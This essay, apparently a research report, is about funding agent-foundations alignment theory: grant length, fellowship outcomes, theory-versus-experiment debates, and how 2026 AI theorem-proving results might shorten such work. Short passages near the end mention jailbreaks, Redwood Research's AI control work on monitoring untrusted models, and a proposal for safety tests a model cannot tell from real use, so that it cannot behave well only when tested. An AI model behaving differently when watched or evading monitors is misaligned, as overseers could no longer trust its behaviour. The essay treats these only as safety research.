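A theorist on one-year grants needs three renewals to work for four unbroken years. For an even chance of getting all three, each would need to be about 79% likely. Logical induction took 39 months, so it would also have needed three renewals if annual grants had funded it from the start.

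This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. It assumes everyone has the same chance of renewal, but funders are more likely to renew grants that went well. Suppose half of all theorists have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half have a 45% chance. The average for the first renewal is still 70%, but 47% of theorists now get through all three, and most of those who drop out are people the funder had doubts about. Theorists can also apply to several funders. With two independent applications that each have a 45% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's two-person group, had five sources of money in a single year.

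A refusal also doesn't always end the research. Demski continued for months on small donations while he looked for a larger one, but the search took up much of his research time. The calculation leaves out time lost to seeking funding, which also affects people who win every renewal.

The assumption that refusals are independent is too optimistic, because a financial shock can affect every theorist at once. Bergal and colleagues reported that when money was short in 2023, the LTFF put on hold about 40% of the grants that had passed its new, higher standard. They expected to make several of these grants after raising more money, but anyone who needed one to pay rent still had to wait.

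A funder can also close. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the fund no longer takes applications. Even if their last grant went well, its former grantees now have to persuade a funder that has not followed their work. This matters most to people whose work is hard to judge, because a funder who has followed them for two years has learned things that an application form can't convey.

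### What happened when biologists got longer awards

The best-known study of long awards compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, usually appoints scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. It selects people rather than projects and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, usually gives three- to five-year grants for specific projects, with results promised in advance.

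Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, the economists compared its appointees with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom still needed NIH grants, rather than with ordinary biologists. They removed people who had no reasonable match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointment, and compared how each group's output changed.

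The preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the 1% most cited. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. An increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. Their choice of topics also changed more, and their work drew citations from a wider range of journals.

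The timing is especially relevant to theory. For three years after the appointments, the two groups did about equally well, though the prize winners may have been slightly ahead. The HHMI scientists pulled away only after four or five years, so a funder who had judged the programme after two would have concluded that it made no difference.

HHMI is deliberately lenient at first. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the rest after the second. A scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the second decision but not the first. This fits Manso's theory that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give good feedback along the way.

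Mario Capecchi's career, as Azoulay and colleagues describe it, shows how much a scientist may have to gamble under the usual system. In 1980 he proposed three projects to the NIH. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if it failed. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. Even this gamble depended on a grant that lasted several years.

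HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its committees may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, and they produced no more papers per dollar than the NIH's did. The economists argue that the incentives explain most of the difference, but they can't separate the effect of longer awards from the effects of freedom, feedback and extra money.

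The scientists were also much more secure than most alignment theorists, since they had university posts and ran laboratories of 10 to 25 people. Even the shorter awards in the comparison lasted about three years, so the study can't show how much harm a three-month grant does. If anything, its results suggest that three years may be too short for the riskiest work.

When HHMI ends a scientist's appointment, it keeps paying them for two more years while they look for other money. A shorter version of this would be fairly cheap for a funder of theory. If the funder gave one-year grants, renewed 70% of them and paid everyone else for another six months, the extra cost would average 30% of half a year's pay per grant, or 15% of the funder's budget. Six months would cover the wait for SFF's 2026 decisions, though possibly not the wait for payment.

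### What professors would do with a longer grant

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of length by asking 4,175 professors at about 150 American research universities about imaginary grants. Each professor read about a grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and random length (two to ten years), then picked the two most important changes it would let them make in their research. The five options included taking more risk and working faster.

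Doubling the length of a grant lowered the share of the professors who chose to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. On average, length had no clear effect on the professors' willingness to take risks, but those with tenure, who have permanent jobs, became more willing. Doubling the length moved them about seven points further toward risk than professors without tenure. Myers and Tham think that professors without tenure face a decision about their own jobs too soon for a longer grant to make much difference.

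All these effects are small. When Myers and Tham scaled them to realistic changes in grant design (15% to 30%), the share of professors choosing a given strategy moved by only one or two percentage points.

In a second experiment, the professors compared a shorter grant with one lasting six to ten years, and said how much money the longer one would have to offer to be equally attractive. They wanted more money much more than more time, and on average would give up only about $57,000 for an extra year, or 7% of a typical grant in the experiment.

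That is evidence that longer grants alone won't make researchers bolder, but it is weaker evidence about theorists who have no employer. A professor's university usually keeps paying a salary when a grant ends, so an extra year mainly allows more time to spend the same research money. A longer grant does little for a theorist who lives on it unless it also provides more money. Demski's grant, for example, was his salary. If a funder had offered him the same $144,000 over two years instead of one, he would have had to live on half as much each year or do other work.

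The professors also expected to find other funding. On average they already had about $430,000 guaranteed for the next five years, and they spent 9% of their working time, about a month each year, raising more. The shortest imaginary grant lasted two years, which is the longest award the Alignment Project recommends. Only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, though their publication and funding records were close to those of the professors who didn't. They also reported what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do.

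Under MIRI's old arrangement, employees did not have to find a new employer whenever an approach failed. If Myers and Tham are right that longer grants encourage risk only when a researcher also has a secure job, a two-year grant cannot fully replace that security. Professors who receive Alignment Project grants have similar security, but Dovetail's fellows do not.

### Why a funder might still prefer short grants

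A funder who cannot judge a theory has good reason to make short grants, because they limit how much money it can lose. In *Fund People, not Projects V*, José Luis Ricón (2021) argues that a series of shorter grants, with a review after each one, can pay for most long projects. Ricón found very little evidence on whether grants of one, two or ten years work best, but every long project Ricón could think of could have been assessed along the way. The Human Genome Project, for example, took more than a decade but produced useful results throughout. Someone working on an obscure mathematical problem might have no solution after a year, but people who have tackled similar problems could still tell whether the attempts were sensible.

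Ricón applies this argument to Max Planck, whom supporters of long awards often cite because he took about 20 years to reach his quantum theory. Ricón thinks Planck could have lived on a series of ordinary grants, because he did not spend all 20 years on one problem. Planck published other research throughout and impressed Hermann von Helmholtz, the leading German physicist.

Logical induction partly supports this view. Garrabrant's failed attempts ruled out a plausible approach and led to a precise test for the next one. Demski was almost the only person who could have explained this to a funder, and he was working closely with Garrabrant, so his opinion would not have been independent. Ricón accepts that the argument for frequent reviews is weaker when progress is hard to assess. A funder can then review the work less often, or set up a panel that understands the whole plan and follows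 it from one stage to the next.

The LTFF's support for Alexander Turner shows how a series of small grants can let a sceptical funder change his mind. After the two grants of $30,000 in 2020 and 2021, the fund gave Turner $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship at a university research centre. It then approved $220,000 for a full year of work. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grants, had never been very excited by Turner's choice of topics. But he found more insight in the work than he had expected, and according to Bergal and colleagues he considered these grants probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. The first three grants came to $91,500, and the LTFF could have stopped after any of them. However, Turner did not have to live on the LTFF's money alone.

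Short trials can also save a lot of money. Suppose one newcomer in ten has a talent for theory, and two years of support cost $200,000 per person. A funder who supports all ten for two years spends $2 million. If the funder first gives each of them a three-month fellowship, which PIBBSS estimates at $30,000 each, the trials cost $300,000. Supporting the best one for two years brings the total to $500,000, a quarter of the cost of supporting all ten.

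This works only if three months are enough to identify the best person. If Altair is right about onboarding, a fellowship mostly shows how quickly someone learns and how well they explain what they have learned. Those are useful signs, but they don't show whether the person will have a new idea in the third year. The saving also depends on having $200,000 to fund the person chosen. Without it, the funder has spent $300,000 on training and has nobody doing long-term research.

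### Where fellows go next

Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships on AI safety or AI policy, including some who were still taking part. About a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. PIBBSS was close to the average:

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
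|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 8 (25.8%) | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| MATS | 218 | 45 (20.6%) | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| ERA, another research fellowship | 84 | 25 (29.8%) | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |

Clay thinks it is inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to take another fellowship afterwards, since all nine programmes are meant to lead straight to a job. One reader reasonably replied that some people may need six months to change careers and others three. For theory, a second fellowship may even be an advantage. A newcomer who needs three months of onboarding has no time left for research in a single three-month fellowship, but gets three months of research from a second one on the same subject. If the second programme expects a new topic, the onboarding may start again.

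The PIBBSS percentages come from very few people, so one more person taking a second fellowship would have raised the last figure from 9.7% to 12.9%. PIBBSS had 73 alumni by early 2026, and Clay could count only those who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because people may leave out less prestigious programmes and current fellows have not yet had time to start another.

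Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, but did so quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition. Two readers were surprised that the figure was so high. Even if the estimate is right, it includes people who moved into policy, management or experiments on current models as well as those who stayed in theory. Clay has not yet measured how many alumni remain in the field one, two or three years after a fellowship, and the data do not show whether anyone is still working on the same problem.

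## Does dependence on small grants change which theory gets done?

Theorists on short grants have to persuade a funder every few months, so they may start to choose problems that appeal to funders. Ryan Kidd of MATS raised a version of this worry in September 2024, when he gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund. He suspected that PIBBSS was moving from "blue sky" research, meaning speculative work with no early application, towards mainstream interpretability, which studies the inner workings of current models. He thought the move might bring in more money but would be a mistake, because people with strange ideas needed a reputable place to work on them.

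Kidd saw blue-sky research as insurance. Some of it has little chance of success, but it could be vital if AI is harder to make safe, or AGI takes longer to arrive, than he expects. One reader doubted that the research would ever be useful. The reader argued that developers would use easier methods that work only if AI improves gradually, and that if it improved suddenly, good theory that nobody had applied would not help. Kidd replied that theory would matter more after a long slowdown, or if people had to check alignment research done by AI systems. The reader found the second case the most persuasive argument for agent foundations.

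Kidd also admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative theory and would rather defer to experts. So even a funder who wants more of this research may be unable to tell which work is good.

### How soon should a theory meet an experiment?

Nora Ammann, who by then sat on the PIBBSS board but no longer ran it, replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research of its first two years. She thought theorists who work without experiments struggle to know what to do next or whether they are making progress. She had seen many attractive ideas come to nothing because nobody had turned them into a claim about a real system. She wanted theorists to treat finding a test as part of the work, though she did not want to reject every project that lacked one.

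Ammann's argument is too strong as a claim about mathematics. When Scott Garrabrant was working on logical induction, he had two exact requirements, so he knew when an algorithm failed them and when one finally succeeded. No experiment would have helped. But the proof could not show whether he had chosen the right requirements for real AI systems. Ammann's argument is much stronger there, because theorists are most likely to fool themselves when they choose definitions, and researchers in agent foundations spend much of their time choosing them.

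Ammann wanted PIBBSS to specialise in early-stage ideas. She proposed rating ideas on a scale like the nine-point one engineers use for the readiness of new technology, which runs from a basic principle to a system that works in use. PIBBSS would take ideas from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7, when they would have some evidence that outsiders could assess and their supporters could look for money elsewhere. Her main example was Simplex, though she acknowledged that its founders' ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them. Simplex is therefore weak evidence that PIBBSS can bring an idea from level 1 to that stage.

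Lucas Teixeira, then research director of PIBBSS, denied that it had abandoned its original purpose. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system, so researchers have to learn from things that partly resemble one. Teixeira thought current neural networks were arguably better stand-ins than most, and he preferred quick tests on them to the older sequence of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering. He did not want to impose this preference on everyone, and after MIRI's change of strategy he saw a case for PIBBSS to host research he would not have chosen himself.

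He also warned that researchers go wrong when they forget that current systems are only stand-ins. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, where a Ponzi scheme's spokesman tells doubters to ignore abstract theories and look at the data, which show that every investor got back 144% after two years. The data are accurate but predate the scheme's collapse. A theory that passes every test on today's models could fail in the same way on a more capable system. However, the story works because readers already have a good theory of Ponzi schemes, and it doesn't help them choose between rival theories of AI.

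Adam Scholl, another commenter, questioned Teixeira's reading of history. Scholl agreed that most great new theories had involved some contact with evidence, but said this was often in ways that other scientists of the time would not have recognised. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying their work depended on "immediate feedback loops", and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira said it would, and that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances of their day.

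Both have a point. Carnot's subject was the steam engine, and Shannon worked in a telephone company's laboratory. But Carnot analysed an ideal engine that nobody could build, and engineers largely ignored his book during his lifetime. Darwin had the idea of natural selection in 1838 and published his book on it in 1859, after years of work on barnacles and pigeons. All three men had plenty of evidence, but Carnot and Darwin could not have shown a funder a successful test within a few months.

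Teixeira's answer is also more convincing for some PIBBSS programmes than for others. Mentors make the final choices for the riskier three-month summer fellowship. Affiliates, who can stay for up to a year, need a proven record, and Dušan Nešić said that PIBBSS found them mostly by word of mouth and in very limited public rounds. Carnot had published nothing before his book, so he might have got the summer fellowship but probably wouldn't have become an affiliate.

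### "Not really math, not really science"

Alex Altair of Dovetail had a similar argument with his readers a year later. In *Agent foundations*, he describes his field as neither mathematics nor science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, but he wants a theory of real agents. He also does not think he needs new observations, which scientists usually collect. He is not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones.

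Nate Showell, a reader, thought agent foundations had the same problem as string theory, whose critics complain that physicists cannot test it because it concerns energies far beyond any experiment. In agent foundations, Showell thought, the untestable subject was idealised superintelligent systems. Altair replied that most researchers in the field do not work that way and that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current systems. When Showell asked to see some of these predictions, Altair had none and would not be surprised to need a few more years.

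Cole Wyeth, another theorist, predicted that language models would be fairly good at predicting data from Solomonoff's universal distribution without any extra training, and apparently they are. This distribution is an ideal rule for prediction that favours patterns that short programs can produce. Wyeth called the link to theory very loose, and many other views of language models would probably lead to the same prediction.

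The anonymous critic whose reply was longer than Altair's essay made an argument that was harder to answer. The critic argued that the theory may not apply to humans or language models because both are too messy, but that Nate Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to be messy too, so a theory that covers only tidy agents might be useless when people most need it. The critic quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to support the general case against elegant theories of intelligence. Ngo then joined the discussion to say his views had changed dramatically and he now largely accepted the position he used to criticise.

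Two readers also disputed Altair's claim that Alan Turing studied computation to build better computers. They replied that Turing was trying to settle a problem in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, and that the practical work came later. Altair said he was not very confident about the history. If the readers are right, Turing's example supports funding curiosity rather than Altair's approach of trying to produce mathematics for a particular use.

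Mateusz Bagiński, a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, was partly persuaded by Altair but thought agents might turn out to be more like biology than computation. Biologists first found by measurement that an animal 10,000 times heavier than another needs only about 1,000 times as much energy, and theorists later explained this by the way blood vessels and similar networks branch. Without the measurements, the theorists would probably not have looked for an explanation. Bagiński considers it an open question whether the study of agents is this kind of subject. The argument continued in 2026, when Fernand0's *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* called the demand for empirical grounding "a meaningless valley of compromise".

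### Did PIBBSS change its mix of projects?

Published accounts of the first three cohorts allow only a rough comparison. For 2022, PIBBSS gave an approximate share for agent foundations. The figures for the next two years are minimums because they count only projects that PIBBSS or its mentors described in some detail.

| Cohort | Fellows | Agent foundations | Work with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
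| 2022 | 20 | about 5 (25%) | no count |
| 2023 | 18 | at least 2 (11%) | at least 1 (6%) |
| 2024 | 12 | at least 2 (17%) | at least 3 (25%) |

The numbers are consistent with a move towards work on current models, but they are too small to prove a decline in theory. One more theorist in 2024 would have brought agent foundations back to 25%. PIBBSS did choose interpretability as its example of strong research that year.

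In the exchange with Kidd, Ammann had also said that she wanted about 10–15% of fellows to do experimental machine learning, partly because they improved discussions among the others, and that she would start to worry above 20%. A former mentor who worked on interpretability suggested 10–20%. In a group of 12, Ammann's preferred share is one or two people. At least three fellows worked with language models in 2024, so if experimental work is defined broadly, PIBBSS had already passed her 20% threshold.

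### Do funders cause the change, or do researchers prefer it?

Funders may reward theorists who promise a test. Researchers may also have decided for themselves that tests lead to better theory. Ammann gave the second explanation and said her thinking began to change in summer 2023. But the LTFF was also short of money that summer, so the timing fits both explanations.

PIBBSS's experience in 2022 does not clearly support Ammann's account. That year's agent foundations projects made steadier progress, which would have been a reason to take on more theorists, but the shortage of written results is closer to what bothered Ammann.

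Kidd's own remarks make the funding explanation less convincing in this case. He wrote that large funders had been moving away from both interpretability and agent foundations, towards applied research and tests of what models can do. If PIBBSS had mainly wanted to please those funders, interpretability would have been an odd choice.

Funding can also change a field without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of all newcomers want to prove theorems and half want to run experiments, and funders accept 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. Three-quarters of the people who get grants will then be experimenters, even if they all chose the work on its merits.

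Established theorists do not seem to switch subjects easily. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat lost their jobs when MIRI closed its agent foundations team, but kept working on similar questions. Dovetail used its ARIA grant to advertise a fellowship in "graduate-level mathematics", not machine learning. But all of them found money, and to tell whether dependence on grants changes which theory gets done, one would need to count the theorists who found none, since they may have changed subject or left.

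Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A funder could test whether its evaluators reward planned experiments by hiding the experiments from half of them and seeing whether that half gave the same applications lower scores. To learn what researchers prefer, someone could ask theorists what they would do with three years of unrestricted money, then compare the answers with their latest grant applications. If the unrestricted plans contained just as many experiments, funding pressure would be a poor explanation for the experiments in the applications.

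Funders also differ in their attitude to theory. A member of the PIBBSS team complains in *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* that people distribute millions of dollars based on little more than slogans for or against it. Some empty projects get funded because they use fashionable words and no funder knows enough to notice. Other funders dismiss even modest improvements to known methods as too theoretical. The essay also describes an "elegance trap", in which someone with a good early result keeps generalising it long after this has stopped producing new ideas. Funders who rely on reputation are especially likely to fund such work.

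### Should theorists publish in journals?

Altair thinks that AI safety researchers who gather around LessWrong are mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues. In his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he argues that they should try harder to make their work understandable to other researchers. But he wrote that although someone with the right skills could probably have turned his first fellows' work into papers, most of these would have wasted readers' time. He was open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results.

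Short grants make journal publication harder, because review can easily outlast a fellowship. A forum post may be enough for a private donor who already reads the forum. University and government reviewers are more used to papers, so theorists may write more papers as they rely more on public money. Dovetail's first fellows, on an LTFF grant, wrote posts, and Santiago Cifuentes later wrote a full paper there with ARIA funding. The change could be due to the funder, or to Cifuentes having a result.

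The leader of PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship saw a different obstacle in the lack of a venue devoted to this kind of basic research, and also wanted people outside AI safety to help judge the work by the better academic standards. A specialist journal like the one Iliad is incubating might help provide a venue, but it will do less to bring in outside judgment if its reviewers all come from the same small community.

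### How to make theory useful to a company

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, spoke about the gap between theorists and experimenters at a London workshop attended by more than 200 people on 2–3 March 2026. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the workshop's host, FAR.AI, Shah argued that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how companies train and run modern systems. He advised theorists to choose topics practitioners care about, make testable predictions, offer concrete solutions and allow for computing costs and the difficulty of implementation.

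Shah had given similar advice in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 4 December 2025. His simplest suggestion was to ask someone at a company whether the research would be useful before starting it. He also said that outside work should normally provide either a solution or a way to measure something. A safety method will probably fail if it slows down every answer or needs several teams to change different parts of the system. He recommended the simplest method that works, and complained that academia rewards complicated methods and comparisons with poorly tuned alternatives. This is a reason for theorists to be careful about how far they adapt to journals.

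Few agent foundations projects would pass these tests. According to *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail does not expect most of its work to give engineers something they can calculate and use directly, but hopes that better understanding will lead to better rules of thumb. Shah told Wiblin that his team is unlikely to use research that only improves understanding, unless it concerns a core problem. But he called such research good and said people should do it, because it may lead to solutions later. His advice was only for people who want a company to use their work more or less immediately.

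Companies' research needs can also change faster than a theorist can work. Outside researchers used to publish many jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safety rules, and concluded that companies could not align their models. Shah said that DeepMind had not tried to stop jailbreaks then, because its models were too weak for misuse to be a serious worry. Now that the models are stronger, his team would gladly use research on defences. A theorist who had consulted DeepMind two years too early might have stopped working on them.

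Conceptual work can still influence a company quickly. When asked which outside research had helped DeepMind most, Shah named the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Redwood's researchers study how to use a capable model safely even if it may be trying to cause harm. They distinguish such "untrusted" models from weaker, "trusted" ones that can help monitor them. Shah's team had always planned to monitor its systems, but Redwood gave it a better way to evaluate how well the monitoring works.

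Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon gave an example from game theory at the London workshop. A player with imperfect recall cannot remember earlier moves, so it may not know which stage of a game it has reached. Conitzer proposed using the theory of such games to design safety tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use, so that it cannot behave well only during tests. This is formal theory about a problem that companies already have. But Conitzer had a professorship and several years of funding, so he had far more time to find a use for his theory than a fellow with ten weeks.

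## Does AI that proves theorems shorten the work?

A fellow with ten weeks could get much further if AI did part of the research. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled two famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so theorists can reasonably expect help with proofs. How much time that help saves depends on how much of the work in alignment theory is proving theorems.

One of the two problems concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better methods multiply the work by less than two for each extra switch, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed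 that no method can get this factor below some limit greater than one. Computer scientists have built many other results on this proposal, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. On large enough puzzles, it is therefore faster than any algorithm whose running time grows by a fixed factor above 1 with each added variable. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI announced a similar result from its own model on 26 October.

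On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation with complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that does not. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal model had the proof on 14 November, nine days after it read a construction from OpenAI's work on an easier version of the problem.

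Nobody appears to have announced a major alignment theorem that AI found in 2026, and theorists have published little about how much time AI saves them, so the evidence on whether it shortens their work is indirect. A theorist has to choose a question, find the right definitions, guess what is true, prove it, check the proof and explain it to others. In mathematics, AI has clearly sped up some of these steps much more than others.

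### Two theorems that Dovetail could not afford to check

During Dovetail's first fellowship in 2024–25, Alex Altair tried to pay contractors to write two existing proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The proofs were of the good regulator theorem of 1970 and the internal model principle from control engineering. The internal model principle is, roughly, that a controller can cancel a recurring disturbance perfectly only if it contains a model of whatever produces the disturbance.

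Altair wrote in his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that many people were interested, but that he soon concluded the work would probably cost far more than it was worth. He still wanted the proofs, and invited anyone who could do them at a reasonable price to persuade him.

AI has since made this kind of work much faster. In 2026, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million and five years for a project in which he promised to formalise only part of the argument. He congratulated Anthropic in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, but wondered whether it had spent more money than he had.

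Altair never published a price for his two theorems, and there is no public price for proving them with AI, so any estimate is rough. The theorems are decades old and much easier than the invariant subspace problem, whose Lean proof has 3,753 lines. If each one took as many tokens as the search for the 3-SAT algorithm, at an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, it would cost $700, the same as 28 hours of a Dovetail fellow's time at $25 an hour. The two together would cost less than the group's website did. This estimate leaves out the text the model has to read, failed attempts and the time someone would spend checking the result. Even at several times the price, Altair could probably afford both.

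He might get less from them than he hoped. People already read more into the good regulator theorem than it proves, and a Lean proof wouldn't correct that misunderstanding.

### Who checks that the theorem means the right thing?

In the new results, too, no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that Anthropic acknowledges this in its own files. A separate document lists the differences. For example, the operator in the paper is a stronger kind of limit than the one in the Lean version.

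Someone therefore had to compare the Lean statement with the original problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026) traced the statement's definitions back to Lean's standard library and confirmed that they describe the original problem. The audit also tested a version without the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false, and the proof failed, as it should. Three separate checking programs accepted the version with the requirement.

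That is a big improvement for a problem with a history of mistakes. In 2013 two specialists announced the opposite answer, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew their paper. A 2023 preprint also reached the opposite answer. Once a Lean proof exists, specialists can concentrate on a short statement and its definitions instead of looking for gaps in every line. Buzzard expects this to make reviewing mathematics papers far less painful. It could also help ILIAD's conference proceedings, because reviewers there often had to judge work outside their expertise.

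But people can still overestimate the importance of a correct theorem. Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* confirms that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables (switches) and clauses (rules), too many for any computer to store.

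Some alignment theorists use computational complexity to prove that an overseer or an AI system cannot do certain tasks. Any such proof that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer works. The tasks may still be just as hard in practice, but explaining why takes a person who understands both complexity theory and alignment.

### Explaining a proof that nobody wrote

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release its 3-SAT result. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo found the first version unreadable, so they produced a clearer one before the release, according to Xu Yue's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's team then planned a fully readable proof, an online review meeting by the end of the year and an in-person one in 2027. The page for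 Anthropic's version has a label stating that people understand "some parts" of it.

Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, had a similar complaint about another proof by OpenAI. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that the proof explained routine preliminaries at length and then introduced the crucial idea deep in the paper, without comment. There was a Lean proof, but he wrote that it "doesn't give me any understanding."

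A new proof can sometimes be explained quickly. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a self-contained account of the invariant subspace proof within days. But that proof is only five pages long, and it answers a question that specialists already knew well. In alignment theory, even close colleagues can find one another's ideas obscure for years, as Abram Demski did with Sam Eisenstat's. A new theorem in an unfamiliar formalism would probably take longer to explain.

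### How much faster would logical induction have been?

Logical induction took 39 months. Scott Garrabrant spent about 32 of them looking for the central idea and about seven on the proofs and the paper. The table shows how long the project would have taken if AI had sped up different parts of it.

| What AI speeds up | Search for the idea | Proof and write-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 months | 7 months | 39 months |
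| Proof and write-up, tenfold | 32 months | 0.7 months | about 33 months |
| The same, and the search twofold | 16 months | 0.7 months | about 17 months |
| The same, and the search tenfold | 3.2 months | 0.7 months | about 4 months |

Speeding up just the proofs and writing would have saved only about six months, so Garrabrant would still have needed almost three years of funding. If the search had also been ten times faster, the project would have taken only slightly longer than a fellowship.

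AI can help with part of a search like this. Garrabrant and his colleagues spent much of their time on algorithms that failed, and AI can try ideas far faster than people. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Claude chose its own approach and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each did part of the work. They ran thousands of numerical checks. Claude did not prove the hypothesis in those sessions, but it found a new lower bound in the same area.

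However, Claude had an exact target. Garrabrant had one too, so an AI system could have tested candidate algorithms against it. Most problems on Dovetail's agenda don't have an exact target yet. Anthropic (2026) argued in a February roundup that the hard part of research is working out the question. The results from that autumn are compatible with this, since people had written down both questions decades earlier.

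AI that proves theorems quickly might still help theorists find definitions. A definition often fails because it has a consequence its author did not foresee. Santiago Cifuentes's definition of a goal, for instance, made the world-model theorem hold even for agents that cannot tell states apart. An AI system could look for consequences like this as soon as a theorist writes down a definition, so theorists might discard a bad one in an afternoon instead of a year. They could also change one condition and see whether the theorem still holds, as the auditors did when they dropped the word "closed".

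AI that proves theorems would help most with rejecting definitions. Someone still has to decide whether a strange consequence of a definition is a flaw in it or a discovery about agents, and Lean cannot check that decision.

### Should grants become shorter?

If AI shrinks years of work to months, funders could rely on short grants without losing much. This argument is good for problems that already have exact definitions, such as removing an assumption from a known theorem. It is also stronger for branches of theory that build on decades of established mathematics, such as singular learning theory and computational mechanics. AI seems well suited to a task like Yevgeny Liokumovich's at PIBBSS, deriving the smaller terms in Watanabe's formula, but much less suited to defining trust between agents.

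AI that proves theorems could change which theory people work on, even if funders stay neutral. A fellow with three months has an obvious reason to choose a precise problem that AI may solve over a vague one that it may not.

Small institutes may also have to wait for these gains, because both of the autumn results came from internal models that a Dovetail fellow cannot use. As such models become available, a theorist's budget will need to cover computing as well as a salary. At the prices assumed above, computing would add little to the budget unless the theorist runs many long searches.

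A funder also can't learn from a machine-checked proof whether the theorem will reduce the risk from AI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's work would. Applicants with good AI tools could soon submit ten correct theorems where they used to submit one, and a hurried evaluator would then have even less idea which ones mattered.

The evidence so far suggests that developing definitions is still the slow part of agent foundations. A funder who accepts this would support a few people to work on the same problem for several years and pay for AI to test their ideas, but use short grants for problems that someone has already made precise.

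### Preparing people to judge research by AI

In the 2024 discussion of PIBBSS, Ryan Kidd also argued for long support on the grounds that people may have to check alignment research done by AI. This became easier to imagine in autumn 2026. His argument does not depend on theorists proving anything important themselves.

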